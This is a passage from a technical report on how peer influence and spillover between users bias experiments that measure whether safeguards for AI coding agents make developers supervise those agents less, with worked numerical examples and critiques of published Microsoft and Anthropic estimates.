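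The two studies conflict less than they seem to. At Microsoft, the strongest associations were with trying a tool for the first time. In the experiment, over 90% of workers with a licence tried Copilot at least once, so there was little variation in first use for colleagues to explain. The experiment's measure of use is closer to Microsoft's measure of retention, for which the associations were also weaker. The large role of firm identity is consistent with imitation, because if everyone in a firm copies everyone else, the whole firm ends up with unusually high or low use, which shows up in the statistics as an effect of the firm.

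The experiment was also partly contaminated because some workers in the control group obtained licences. Dillon and colleagues adjusted for this by using the random assignment as an instrument, scaling the difference between the groups by how much the assignment changed actual use. This accounts for people who don't follow their assignment, but it can't remove any effect that one worker's licence has on a colleague who never gets one.

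Teammates can differ widely in how often they use the same AI tool. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, interviewed 27 pairs of developers at a large software company. Each pair consisted of a frequent and an infrequent Copilot user with the same manager, role and main programming language. Over about eight weeks, the frequent users used Copilot on a median of 33 days and the infrequent users on 5.5. The researchers selected pairs for this contrast, so the gap isn't typical. They also found a plausible route for influence, since demonstrations on a team's own tasks can change how useful developers think the tool is.

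### Why similar behaviour doesn't prove influence

If developers run more unsupervised sessions when their teammates do, they may be imitating each other, but other causes would produce the same pattern. In some cases, an analyst could not distinguish between these causes even with more data of the same kind.

Let *y* be the percentage of a developer's sessions that are unsupervised and *x* the developer's years of experience with agents. Write *ȳ* and *x̄* for the team's averages. In one possible world, nobody imitates anyone, but experienced teammates write better tests, which makes it safer for everybody to leave an agent alone:

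y = 2x + 2x̄

In another world, teammates' experience has no such benefit, but people imitate the team's average behaviour:

y = 2x + 0.5ȳ

Averaging the imitation equation over the team gives ȳ = 2x̄ + 0.5ȳ, so ȳ = 4x̄. Substituting this back into the equation gives y = 2x + 2x̄, the same equation as in the world without imitation. Each developer's predicted y is therefore the same in both worlds.

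Imitation between teammates changes the effect of an intervention. Suppose a safeguard directly raises Ana's unsupervised share by 10 percentage points, and Ben is her only teammate. Ben's share doesn't change if there is no imitation, but if there is, they influence each other until Ana's share has risen by 15 points and Ben's by 5. An experimenter needs to know which of these will happen, and can't tell from the correlation between teammates.

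The economist Charles Manski described this difficulty in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993) and named it the reflection problem. Someone who sees a person and their reflection move together can't tell from the movements alone which is making the other move.

Timing helps a little in working out who influenced whom. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared an engineer's first use with what coworkers had done in the preceding two weeks, and Ben's first use this week can't have caused Ana's use last week. But Ana and Ben might both have tried the tool anyway. People tend to work with others who resemble them, a pattern sociologists call homophily. If both of them like experimenting with new software, and that is partly why they joined the same team, Ana's early adoption will predict Ben's even if he never notices it.

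Shalizi and Thomas (2011) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that following people over time doesn't generally separate peer influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate. If an unmeasured trait affects both who works together and how they behave, Ana's past behaviour contains information about her teammate Ben's trait. It may therefore help predict what Ben does next, even after controlling for his own past behaviour. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

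Researchers can test for peer influence by randomizing what people learn about their peers. Das, Kramer and colleagues (2014) did this at Facebook in *Increasing Security Sensitivity With Social Proof*. They showed each of 50,000 users one of eight announcements about security features, such as alerts for logins from unfamiliar devices. Seven of the announcements mentioned friends' use of the features. Stating how many friends used them worked best, leading 37% more viewers to explore the features than the announcement without social information did. But among people who explored the features, those who had seen a social announcement were no more likely to turn them on. Mentioning friends seems to have drawn attention to the features without making them more appealing.

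Seeing friends adopt a feature may sometimes discourage people from adopting it. In *The Role of Social Influence in Security Feature Adoption* (2015), Das and colleagues analysed how three security features spread among 1.5 million Facebook users. Having more friends who used a feature predicted a lower chance of adopting it when adoption among friends was below a certain level, and a higher chance above that level. The level was lower for features that were easier to notice. The study was observational, so homophily could account for some of this pattern, for instance if the first adopters mostly had friends who cared little about security. But it suggests that influence might not grow steadily with the number of treated colleagues, and that colleagues' use of auto mode could discourage adoption in a company where few people use it and encourage adoption where most do.

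### Adopting a tool is not the same as loosening its permissions

None of these studies measured whether colleagues copy each other's supervision habits. Murphy-Hill and colleagues observed who opened Copilot CLI, but not whether those people approved its actions one at a time. An engineer could try an agent because a colleague did, and then supervise it more closely than the colleague does.

The two kinds of influence may well differ. Microsoft encourages its employees to use AI tools, so adopters had good reason to talk about them. A developer who has turned off permission prompts may keep quiet about it, particularly if company policy discourages it. Colleagues also can't easily see each other's allow rules. An agent that works unattended for hours is much easier to notice. If visibility matters here, as it seemed to on Facebook, developers would be more likely to copy each other's long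 unattended runs than each other's rules, and those runs may also be riskier.

Loose permissions are so common that teammates will often share them by chance. In Anthropic's June figures, about half of active command-line users had an allow rule for shell commands. If developers wrote these rules independently, about 81% of five-person teams would include at least two people with one. To show copying or influence, an analyst would need to find that teammates share these rules more often than this, and then account for homophily (the tendency of similar people to group together) and shared circumstances.

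Robbes and colleagues note that committed configuration files can show which actions an agent may take alone, which need approval and which the team has forbidden. They suggest comparing repositories where agents have more or less autonomy. A researcher could also use the commit histories of public repositories to check whether people who work on a repository with a broad allow rule later add the same rule to their other projects.

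A GitHub search by Robbes and colleagues in October 2025 returned about 141,000 matches for Claude Code's settings folder alone, so there are many files to examine. But examining them would miss rules that developers keep in their personal settings, including nearly all the rules they create by answering "don't ask again". It would also miss people who start sessions in bypass mode, because Claude Code doesn't accept that setting from a repository.

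## What a user-level experiment reports when users affect each other

A company can still randomize individual users and compare those who get a safeguard with those who don't, even if developers copy their colleagues or an admin changes policy because of what some of them do. If the experiment is large, the result will usually be close to the effect of giving the safeguard to one more person while everyone else stays as they are. A vendor deciding whether to ship the safeguard to everyone needs to know the effect of doing that, which can be very different and can even have the opposite sign.

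### Five effects instead of one

An invented example helps to keep the quantities apart. Suppose a vendor adds a check that blocks some dangerous commands in every permission mode. Unlike auto mode, it leaves users to choose whether to approve actions themselves. The outcome is the percentage of a user's sessions that are unsupervised:

unsupervised sessions (%) = 20 + 6Z + 9P

Z is 1 if the user has the check and 0 if not. P is the share of the user's teammates who have it, from 0 to 1. Having the check makes a user relax by 6 percentage points. If all of the user's teammates also have it, the user relaxes by another 9 points, whether through copied rules, imitation or a more permissive admin. These numbers don't come from data, but the form is standard. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (Hu, Li and Wager, 2021) discusses a simplified version of a model that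 Cai and colleagues used to study whether farmers buy insurance when they or their friends attend a training session.

"The effect of the check" is now ambiguous unless we specify which teammates have it. In 2008, Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four effects for situations like this, which are common in vaccine research because one person's vaccination can protect another. The table applies their definitions to a policy that gives the check to half the users in every team, and adds the full-rollout effect.

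| Effect | What it compares | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Users with and without the check, when half of their teammates have it | 30.5 − 24.5 = 6 |
| Indirect | Users without the check, when half of their teammates have it and when nobody does | 24.5 − 20 = 4.5 |
| Total | Users with the check when half of their teammates have it, and users without it when nobody does | 30.5 − 20 = 10.5 |
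| Overall | The average of all users, when half have the check and when nobody does | 27.5 − 20 = 7.5 |
| Full-rollout | The average of all users, when everyone has the check and when nobody does | 35 − 20 = 15 |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The overall effect is smaller here because only half of the users get the direct effect. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) describes the overall effect as the effect of a whole intervention programme relative to no intervention. If the programme covers everyone, the overall effect becomes the full-rollout effect. *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (Eckles, Karrer and Ugander, 2014) takes the comparison between treating everyone and treating nobody as the main quantity of interest in many network experiments.

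The names vary between papers. According to *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), the full-rollout effect is also called the "global average treatment effect" and the "total treatment effect". The latter is easy to confuse with Hudgens and Halloran's total effect, which is 10.5 in the example, while the full-rollout effect is 15. "Indirect effect" also has more than one definition, and Hu and colleagues' version would be 9 here instead of 4.5.

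### Why the experiment gives 6 and not 15

Suppose the vendor assigns the check to each user by coin flip. On average, half of a user's teammates then have the check, whether or not the user has it. Users with the check run 20 + 6 + 4.5 = 30.5% of their sessions unsupervised, and users without it run 20 + 4.5 = 24.5%. Both averages include 4.5 points of spillover, so their difference omits it and is 6 points.

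In an eight-person team, giving Ana the check raises her own figure by 6 points and each of her seven teammates' figures by 9/7, or about 1.3 points. The teammates' increases add up to 9 points, which is the indirect effect as Hu and colleagues define it. Ana's check adds 15 points in total, but her teammates are as likely to be in one group as the other, so the comparison between the groups leaves out their 9 points.

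Repeating the experiment at a different scale can fail to reveal the spillover. If the vendor first gives the check to 10% of users and later to 50%, the difference between the groups is 6 points both times, which is easy to mistake for evidence that users don't affect each other. The spillover appears only in the outcome levels, which rise by 3.6 points in both groups, and those levels also change for other reasons.

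The measured difference between users with and without the check depends on the share of users treated if teammates influence users with the check more than users without it. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) splits each person's outcome into a part that depends on their own treatment, a part that depends on other people's, and an interaction between the two. Suppose the outcome is 20 + 6Z + 4P + 5ZP, where Z is 1 for users with the check and 0 for the rest, and P is the share of users treated. Full rollout still adds 15 points, but the measured difference would be 6.5 with 10% of users treated and 8.5 with 50%. Even with nearly everyone treated, it would be only about 11, because the 4P applies to both groups.

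Interactions can also make the bias hard to predict. *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference* (2026) examines trials in which contamination reaches people who should have had no exposure to the treatment. The usual estimate of the direct effect can then be too close to zero, too far from it or have the wrong sign. If spillover works in the same direction for everyone, the trial underestimates the size of the spillover.

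An experiment that assigns each user by coin flip also gives very little evidence about full rollout. In an eight-person team, the chance that everyone gets the check is 1 in 256. With 10,000 users in 1,250 such teams, everyone would have the check in about five teams, and no one would have it in about five others. For a 50-person organization, the chance that everyone gets it is about one in a quadrillion. Karwa and colleagues prove that reweighting the data cannot solve this problem under designs like this one. Without assumptions about how outcomes depend on treatment, any unbiased estimate of a fixed comparison, such as full rollout against no rollout, can need a sample that grows exponentially with the number of people who affect each user.

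An analyst who assumes a straight line can use a regression to estimate the 9. P varies by chance from team to team, so the regression can compare users with many treated teammates to users with few. This works only if the line really is straight and the analyst knows who affects whom. It works poorly in large organizations, because P hardly varies there. In a 500-person organization where everyone affects everyone, P typically differs from one half by chance by only about 2 percentage points.

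### When every team has a fixed number of treated users

Experimenters often balance the groups within each team, for example by giving the check to exactly four members of every eight-person team. This changes the experiment's result, even though it seems like a harmless improvement on assigning each member by coin flip.

Ana has the check, so three of her seven teammates have it. Ben doesn't, so four of his seven teammates do. Ben gets slightly more spillover than Ana, and the expected difference between the groups is

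6 + 9 × (3/7 − 4/7) = 6 − 9/7 ≈ 4.7

The comparison mixes Ana's own treatment with a small difference in her surroundings, although nobody's response to the check has changed. In a team of *n* people, the expected difference is 6 − 9/(*n* − 1), whatever the fixed number is. Eckles and colleagues call this kind of dependence between assignments a minor exception to independent assignment. That is fair for large groups, since the difference is 5.9 with 100 people, but with eight people it is about 4.7, more than a fifth below the direct effect.

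In a two-person team, the estimated effect changes sign. If only one of Ana and Ben gets the check, that person has no treated teammate and runs 26% of sessions unsupervised, while the other has a treated teammate and runs 29% unsupervised. The vendor would conclude that the check makes people more careful, when it has led both of them to supervise less.

Eck, Morozova and Crawford prove in *Randomization for the susceptibility effect of an infectious disease intervention* (2018) that vaccine trials can go wrong in the same way. If a trial vaccinates a fixed number of people in each group, every unvaccinated person has one more vaccinated companion than a vaccinated person in the same group does, and so may have less exposure to infection. A vaccine that protects those who receive it and also makes them less infectious can then appear to increase the risk of infection. Hudgens and Halloran's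 formula for the direct effect includes this difference in surroundings, because it compares the average outcomes of treated and untreated people. The formula gives a direct effect of 4.7 in the eight-person teams. In this report, the direct effect is the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated users who have the same share of treated teammates, which is 6.

Independent coin flips avoid the problem, at the cost of some teams in which nearly everyone lands in the same group.

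### From unsupervised sessions to the offset share

A difference between 6 and 15 percentage points may not sound dramatic. To see what it does to the offset share, suppose unsupervised sessions cause 10 harms per 10,000 without the check and 6 per 10,000 with it. Supervised sessions cause 2 per 10,000 either way. Harm across all sessions then depends on how many are unsupervised:

| Situation | Unsupervised sessions | Harms per 10,000 sessions |
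| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has the check | 20% | 3.6 |
| Everyone has it and behaviour stays the same | 20% | 2.8 |
| Everyone has it, as predicted from the user-level estimate | 26% | 3.04 |
| Everyone has it, in fact | 35% | 3.4 |

The check would prevent 0.8 harms per 10,000 sessions if nobody reacted to it. Using the 6-point change measured in the experiment, the vendor calculates that changed behaviour offsets 0.24 of these, an offset share of 30%. At full rollout, changed behaviour offsets 0.6, so the true share is 75% and a quarter of the benefit remains, compared with the 70% the vendor expected.

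In this example, each extra percentage point of unsupervised sessions cancels 5% of the benefit, so an increase of 20 points would cancel all of it. Full rollout produces an increase of 15 points.

If the vendor skips the prediction and compares the harms it observes during the experiment, it gets a worse answer. Spillover has raised control users' unsupervised share to 24.5%, so without the check they cause 3.96 harms per 10,000 sessions instead of 3.6. Users with the check cause 3.22. The check therefore appears to prevent 0.74 harms per 10,000 sessions, nearly four times the 0.2 that full rollout would prevent, partly because the experiment itself has raised the control group's harm rate. If the check ran silently on control sessions, 2.98 harms per 10,000 would get past it, and the estimated offset share would be (3.22 − 2.98) / (3.96 − 2.98), or about 24%.

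### Spillover in the other direction

So far, spillover has made users less careful, and the experiment has understated offsetting. If admins tighten rules as use of the check spreads, spillover makes users more careful, and the experiment overstates offsetting. Suppose the coefficient on P is −4 instead of 9. The experiment still shows an increase of 6 points, but full rollout adds only 2. Harm at full rollout is 2.88 per 10,000 sessions, so the true offset share is 10% and the experiment overstates it threefold.

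The same experimental result is compatible with a wide range of outcomes:

| Coefficient on P | Full-rollout effect (points) | True offset share | Offset share from the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 21 | 105% | 30% |
| 9 | 15 | 75% | 30% |
| 0 | 6 | 30% | 30% |
| −4 | 2 | 10% | 30% |
| −6 | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| −10 | −4 | −20% | 30% |

In the top row, the check leaves users worse off than before. In the bottom row, users supervise their agents more closely once everyone has the check. The analyst therefore can't treat the 30% estimate as a lower or upper bound without independent reason to believe that spillover runs in only one direction.

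A coefficient of −6 could arise without any admin. Suppose a team gives its riskiest jobs, which tend to run unattended, to whoever has the check. With half of the team treated, the share of sessions run unsupervised rises to 23% for those users and falls to 17% for the others. The experiment finds a difference of 6 points because jobs have moved between users, although the team as a whole runs as many unsupervised sessions as before. Once everyone has the check, there is nobody to take the risky jobs from, and the difference disappears. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) gives a similar example from economics, in which an urban renewal programme in one town may draw capital away from other towns, so its overall effect is unclear.

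An admin can also remove the difference between the groups by pinning one setting for everyone. Suppose the check goes so well in the first week that an admin makes every session run unsupervised. The unsupervised share is then 100% in both groups, so the measured effect on supervision is zero. If the admin would react the same way to full rollout, harm would be 6 per 10,000 sessions, well above the 3.6 without the check, for an offset share of 400%. Suppose instead that the experiment prompts the admin to require approval of every action. The unsupervised share is then 0% in both groups, and the measured effect is again zero, but the same reaction to full rollout would bring harm down to 2, an offset share of −100%. In both cases, the change would be visible in the organization's own history but not in a comparison between its users.

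Delarue and Lobel (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Static Estimators under Interference*, study how to estimate the effect of a full rollout when the analyst knows only a limit on how strongly any one person can affect another. They consider estimators that weight each person's outcome using only that person's own assignment, including standard comparisons of treated and control users. In one of their examples, five people all affect each other. Each person's outcome starts at 1 and falls by 0.5 for every other person who is treated, but their own treatment has no effect on them. Whenever both groups have members, treated people's outcomes are 0.5 higher than control people's, because each treated person has one fewer treated companion. Yet treating everyone lowers every outcome from 1 to −1, the worst possible value.

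When other people's treatments could together move someone's outcome across its whole possible range, any estimate of this kind from a 50/50 experiment provably has a worst-case error at least as large as that of always answering zero. Spillover probably stays well below that level in a team of developers who copy each other's habits, but it might not in an organization whose admin reacts to what treated users do, because an admin can change everyone's supervision at once.

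For large experiments, Delarue and Lobel suggest treating everyone, measuring the outcome directly, and using assumptions to bound what would have happened without the treatment. A vendor could base those bounds on records from before the rollout, adjusting for any trend toward looser supervision that had already begun.

### When one user's agent damages what another user shares

The examples so far assume that each harm is recorded under the user whose agent caused it, but records often list it under the user who reported it. Suppose Ana has the check and Ben doesn't. If Ana's agent wipes the test database they share, Ben may be the one who reports it, and a harm that the check failed to stop would then count against the control group.

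Harm spillover can make the check look less effective than it is. Suppose half of all harms hit something that the team shares, and the records list each of those as a teammate's loss. About half of the teammates are in each group, so these harms spread evenly between the groups. Users with the check cause 3.22 harms per 10,000 sessions, but the records show about 3.41. Control users cause 3.96, but the records show about 3.78. The check appears to prevent 0.37 harms per 10,000 sessions instead of 0.74.

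The offset share is distorted more if the vendor mixes two kinds of record. The silent check logs what it would have caught under the session where the command ran, while incident reports are counted under the user who lost something. Combining the 2.98 from the logs with the 3.41 and 3.78 from the reports gives an offset share of about 53%, compared with about 24% when both records count incidents by who caused them. The vendor would think users were offsetting more than twice as much as they were, only because the two records assign incidents differently.

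The remedy is to assign each harm to the session where the harmful action happened, and so to that user's group, no matter who was harmed. If Ana's session wipes a database and eight people lose an afternoon, all eight afternoons are assigned to her session. Counting only her own lost time would leave out most of the damage, and counting one incident for each person affected would spread the damage over both groups.

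It isn't always clear which session acted. If every agent on the team connects to the database through the same service account, the database's log won't distinguish Ana's agent from Ben's. Blame is even harder to assign when several sessions contribute. If Ana's agent writes a faulty script for changing the database and Ben's agent runs it a week later, someone could reasonably blame either session, or the person who reviewed the script. An experimenter should choose a rule for such cases in advance, and the people who apply it shouldn't know which users had the check. Otherwise they may resolve doubtful cases in favour of the answer they expect.

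Assigning harms correctly doesn't remove spillover in behaviour. If Ben relaxes because Ana did, any harm his agent then causes still counts against the control group. An accident can also make people more careful. After losing the database, Ben might start reading every command, which would lower harm in the control group for as long as he remembers.

### What the usual estimate converges to

The linear model made it easy to say what the experiment measures, but a real company doesn't know the formula and may not know who affects whom. Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017) prove in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* that the usual comparison still has a definite meaning.

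They define the expected average treatment effect. Given the assignments that an experiment produces, the effect for Ana is how much her outcome changes when only her treatment changes. The expected average treatment effect averages this over all users, starting from the same assignments each time, and then over all the assignments that the experiment could have produced. In the linear example it is 6. If users don't affect each other, it equals the ordinary average treatment effect.

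If independent coin flips assign users to treatment or control, the difference between the treated and control averages gets arbitrarily close to this quantity as the experiment grows, so long as interference is limited. Sävje and colleagues measure interference by counting, for each user, how many people in the sample are connected to them, either because one's treatment affects the other or because a third person's treatment affects both. The average count, as a fraction of the sample size, has to approach zero as the sample grows. The analyst doesn't need to know which users are connected, or whether the spillover is positive or negative.

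Isolated eight-person teams easily meet this condition, because each user's count, including themselves, is 8 however many teams there are. At worst, the error shrinks roughly as it would with one eighth as many independent users.

Organizations are more troublesome when an admin may change the policy in response to any user, because everyone in the organization then shares an influence with everyone else. A sample of many small customers is still fine. But suppose 5,000 of 10,000 users work for one company and the rest work alone. Users then share an influence with about 2,500 users on average, a quarter of the sample, and recruiting more users in the same proportions wouldn't reduce that fraction. Sävje and colleagues show that when the condition fails, there are always possible outcomes for which the estimate never settles on the right value.

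Balanced designs need further conditions. If an experiment fixes the total number of treated users, the average number of people each user affects must grow more slowly than the square root of the sample size. If it pairs users and treats one in each pair, users must rarely affect their own partners. Pairing teammates violates this condition, as in the two-person example.

The usual standard errors can also be too small, because they are calculated as if users' outcomes were independent. Sävje and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimated variance by a measure of how much interference there is. For isolated eight-person teams the multiplier is 8, which makes the standard error about 2.8 times as large. If the vendor had estimated 6 points with a standard error of 1, its 95% confidence interval would widen from about 4 to 8 points to about 0.5 to 11.5. The multiplier allows for a bad case,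 and interference sometimes makes estimates more precise. Neither interval contains the full-rollout effect of 15. The wider interval accounts only for noise in estimating the direct effect, which differs from the full-rollout effect.

Sävje and colleagues state that their quantity isn't the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. They cite Basse and Airoldi's proof that, under similar conditions, no method can reliably estimate that difference, even if the analyst knows who affects whom.

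### When the direct effect is the right target

A user-level experiment is a good way to measure how the check changes one person's habits, given what their colleagues already do. A developer deciding whether to turn it on might want to know this, as might an admin giving it to one new employee. In the linear model, the effect is 6 points in both cases.

The direct effect is also the better test of the offsetting hypothesis as a claim about individuals. Ben has no check, so if he relaxes because Ana did, he takes more risk without any more protection. Full rollout would combine both responses into the 15, which is the figure a company needs because it has to deal with the damage. A psychologist who wants to know whether protection itself makes people careless would prefer the direct effect of 6.

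Hu and colleagues prove that, in an experiment with independent coin flips, slightly raising everyone's chance of treatment changes the average outcome at a rate equal to the direct effect plus their version of the indirect effect. In the example that rate is 6 + 9 = 15, so raising the chance of having the check by one percentage point adds 0.15 points to the average share of unsupervised sessions. The direct effect alone would give 0.06. Sävje and colleagues consider the direct effect relevant when a policy maker is thinking about a small change in how many people receive a treatment. This is true of the effect on the people who receive it, but the policy maker usually cares about everyone.

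A vendor that emails a few hundred more users to recommend the check is making this kind of small change. If it counts only the 6 points for each person it persuades, it misses the 60% of the increase in unsupervised sessions that occurs among those people's colleagues.

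## How a spreading policy distorts estimates over time

In the last example, half of the users had the check and nobody's settings changed during the experiment. In a real firm, settings spread. A pilot group tries a permissive configuration, colleagues copy it, someone adds it to the onboarding guide, and an admin eventually imposes it on everyone or bans it after an incident. This process, called policy diffusion, can make the result of a user-level experiment depend heavily on which week the analyst measures it.

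### From a pilot to a mandate, and sometimes back

Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code began as a pilot. Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that particular divisions and individuals got access through a managed programme from late 2025, and that the access list changed as the programme matured. A pilot can also start with one engineer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Kai Zhou at Nuro began building his own substitute before Anthropic released auto mode. His hook sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine ones and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack. An experiment at Nuro in those months could have counted Zhou as a user without a classifier, even though he was building a substitute for one.

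Informal spread is harder to document. Vorwerck said adoption of auto mode "took hold across engineering" at Gusto, but the account doesn't show who influenced whom. One engineer there wanted fewer interruptions without losing control, and another, on a different team, wanted the speed of bypass mode with less exposure to malicious instructions. They may have chosen auto mode independently, although engineers at Microsoft were more likely to try a new agent when their colleagues already used it.

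Garner Health rolled out Claude Code in February and soon had a company standard. Its engineers now follow a common development process that runs as a plugin of shared skills. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering there, said of the employees, "They don't have to monitor their agents for hours on end anymore." Supervision has therefore dropped across the company, though that isn't necessarily harmful. Vorwerck doesn't mention a lock, so Garner's default may be only a strong recommendation.

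Admins can also reverse a policy quickly. According to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026), companies have been able since June to stop Copilot CLI and VS Code from skipping permission prompts by adding one line to a shared settings file, which Copilot downloads automatically. Soon after April 29, Microsoft announced that most of its engineers would lose their Claude Code licences. Murphy-Hill and colleagues don't link that decision to any incident.

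The closest thing to a reversal after an incident comes from Amazon, though the facts are disputed. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, had an outage in one region. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the outage happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. Amazon blames a misconfigured access role and says the same thing could have happened with any tool. It nonetheless added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. After later outages on its retail site, Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

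None of these accounts follows one permission setting through the whole sequence, and firms can skip stages or go through them in another order.

### A gap that shrinks while the firm relaxes

Suppose a vendor gives half of a firm's users the check from the earlier example. The treated users all trust the check, so they adopt a permissive configuration. Anyone who uses this configuration, with or without the check, runs 35% of their sessions unsupervised instead of 20%. Control users gradually copy the configuration.

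| Week | Control users holding it | Unsupervised, treated | Unsupervised, control | Measured gap (points) | Average rise across the firm (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 35% | 20% | 15 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 30% | 35% | 24.5% | 10.5 | 9.75 |
| 20 | 80% | 35% | 32% | 3 | 13.5 |

The gap is 15 points times the difference between the share of treated users who have the configuration and the share of control users who have it. The rise across the firm is 15 points times the average of those two shares. Copying therefore shrinks the gap and increases the rise.

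Nobody has become more careful, and the firm as a whole supervises its agents less at each measurement. An analyst who plots only the gap, however, would see it fall by four fifths and might conclude that users relaxed while the check was new and then became cautious again.

Even by looking at the two groups separately, an analyst can't tell copying apart from a company-wide trend combined with a fading effect using only this firm's usage figures. If treated users had returned to caution and nobody had copied them, their unsupervised share would have fallen to 23% by week 20 and the control group's would have stayed at 20%. But supervision was loosening for other reasons before auto mode existed. Suppose a company-wide trend adds 12 points to everyone's unsupervised share by week 20, while the effect of the check fades from 15 points to 3. Treated users would then be at 35% and control users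 at 32%, exactly as in the table. With a trend of 4.5 points by week 8, the week 8 row matches too. The analyst also needs to know who holds the configuration, or what happened in firms where nobody had the check.

Harm rates are even more misleading, because the control users have copied the configuration without getting the check. With the harm rates from the earlier example, the results are:

| Week | Harms per 10,000 sessions, treated | Control | Whole firm | Offset share from the experiment |
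| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 75% |
| 8 | 3.4 | 3.96 | 3.68 | 43% |
| 20 | 3.4 | 4.56 | 3.98 | 9% |

The firm's rate rises from 3.6 before the experiment to 3.98 by week 20, so the firm is worse off than if the vendor had never run it. Yet the check now appears to prevent 1.16 harms per 10,000 sessions, nearly six times as many as in week 2, and offsetting seems to have almost disappeared. Giving everyone the check would actually prevent only 0.2 per 10,000, and the true offset share at full rollout is 75%.

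An analyst who knows which users have the configuration can recover the original figure by dividing the measured gap by the difference between the two groups in the share of users who have it. At week 8 that is 10.5 / 0.7 = 15, and at week 20 it is 3 / 0.2 = 15. Dillon and colleagues made a similar adjustment for control workers who obtained Copilot licences. This correction assumes that assignment changes behaviour only through the configuration, and it becomes less precise as the configuration spreads. If the measured gap has a standard error of 1 point, the corrected estimate at week 20 has a standard error of 5 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25.

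The estimate also depends on the length of the trial. If the configuration spreads at a steady rate between the dates in the table, the average gap is about 12.8 points over weeks 2 to 8, but 8.8 over weeks 2 to 20. An early measurement is less contaminated, but it may come before people have learned to trust the check.

The effect of a setting can also grow as people find more uses for the tool. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found that firms that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 were generating about four times as much output with it by March 2026. In the example, if the effect of the configuration doubled to 30 points by the time half of the control users had it, the gap would still be 15 points. A plot of the gap would look flat even though the effect had grown and the configuration had spread.

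### The Microsoft estimate of 24% more pull requests

Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that early adopters of command-line agents merged 24.0% more pull requests than they otherwise would have (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The study measured output rather than supervision, but its control group came from the same company, so the estimate faces a similar risk.

The adopters were engineers who used Claude Code or Copilot CLI between January 5 and 11, 2026. The researchers took a sample of colleagues who never used either tool and split them at random into 10 groups. They fitted a model to 461 days of earlier data to relate the adopters' output to that of the 10 groups. They then used the groups' output over the next 115 days to predict what the adopters would have merged without the tools.

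*Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues, 2015) introduces the method and points out that it assumes the treatment doesn't affect the controls. If an American advertising campaign also raises sales in Canada, using Canada as a control makes the campaign look less effective than it is.

Spillover at Microsoft could have biased the estimate in either direction. One engineer in the company's survey described using the agents to create tools "for our team and others to use". If such tools helped never-users merge more, the estimate is too low. If adopters' extra pull requests gave never-users more code to review and less time to write their own, it is too high. If the prediction moves in proportion to never-users' output, a 3% boost to that output would mean a true lift of about 28%, and a 3% drop would mean about 20%, so spillover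 would have to be fairly large to change the conclusion.

The study avoids the simplest form of contamination because its control group excludes any engineer who tried either tool, including those who copied a colleague. But this means that membership in the control group depended partly on what happened after January 5. By late April, the remaining never-users had gone 16 weeks without trying either tool, and the outcomes of people who go that long may have followed a different trend even without the tools.

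The estimated lift was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April. The drop looks a little like the shrinking gap in the example, but the intervals overlap widely, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues attribute it to sampling noise. They also ran a placebo test using October 2025 as a false rollout date and found a change of −1.1%. This result is reassuring about the model's predictions, but the test can't detect spillover because it covers a period before the real rollout. A more direct test would compare never-users who worked closely with adopters to never-users who didn't, but the study doesn't report one.

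The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with and without the tools. Output was 15.0% higher in weeks with three days of use and 50.1% higher with five or more. This comparison excludes engineers who never used the tools. But even in weeks without an agent, an engineer works among colleagues who have one, so the comparison misses any benefit that colleagues' agents bring in both kinds of week.

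Contamination may also help explain why an earlier study found a gain in output that faded. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, the gain was gone by the third month. They suggest this was because Cursor was an older kind of tool and later adopters were less keen. Or the comparison projects may have been taking up AI tools too. He, Miller and colleagues acknowledge that projects in both groups may have used other tools, some of which leave no visible trace, and ran extra checks using the tools they could identify.

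Researchers often drop the controls that spillover might have affected. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) notes that these controls are often the most useful for the prediction, and that dropping the wrong ones can leave a large bias. At Microsoft, this would leave the never-users with no adopters nearby, who would probably also be the least like the adopters.

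Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, keep the doubtful controls and solve for the spillover. Suppose division A adopts a setting, B may have copied it, and C certainly hasn't. Earlier data show that A normally moves like half of B plus half of C, and that B moves like 40% of A plus 60% of C. After the rollout, A is 12 points above its prediction and B exactly matches its own, so B looks unaffected. But B's prediction includes A, which has risen. The two true effects therefore satisfy

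A's effect = 12 + 0.5 × B's effect

B's effect = 0 + 0.4 × A's effect

The solution is 15 points for A and 6 for B. The correction depends on C really being unaffected.

### Anthropic's comparisons of auto mode

Anthropic reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, but it doesn't specify whom it compared them with, over what period, or whether it compared people within the same organization. If the comparison group is their colleagues, shared tools and extra reviewing could bias the figure in either direction, as at Microsoft. The figure also depends on how widely auto mode has spread. Early on, its users are mostly enthusiasts, but once a company has made it the default, the people still in Manual mode are an unusual group. The difference between the groups could therefore change a lot even if auto mode's effect stayed the same.

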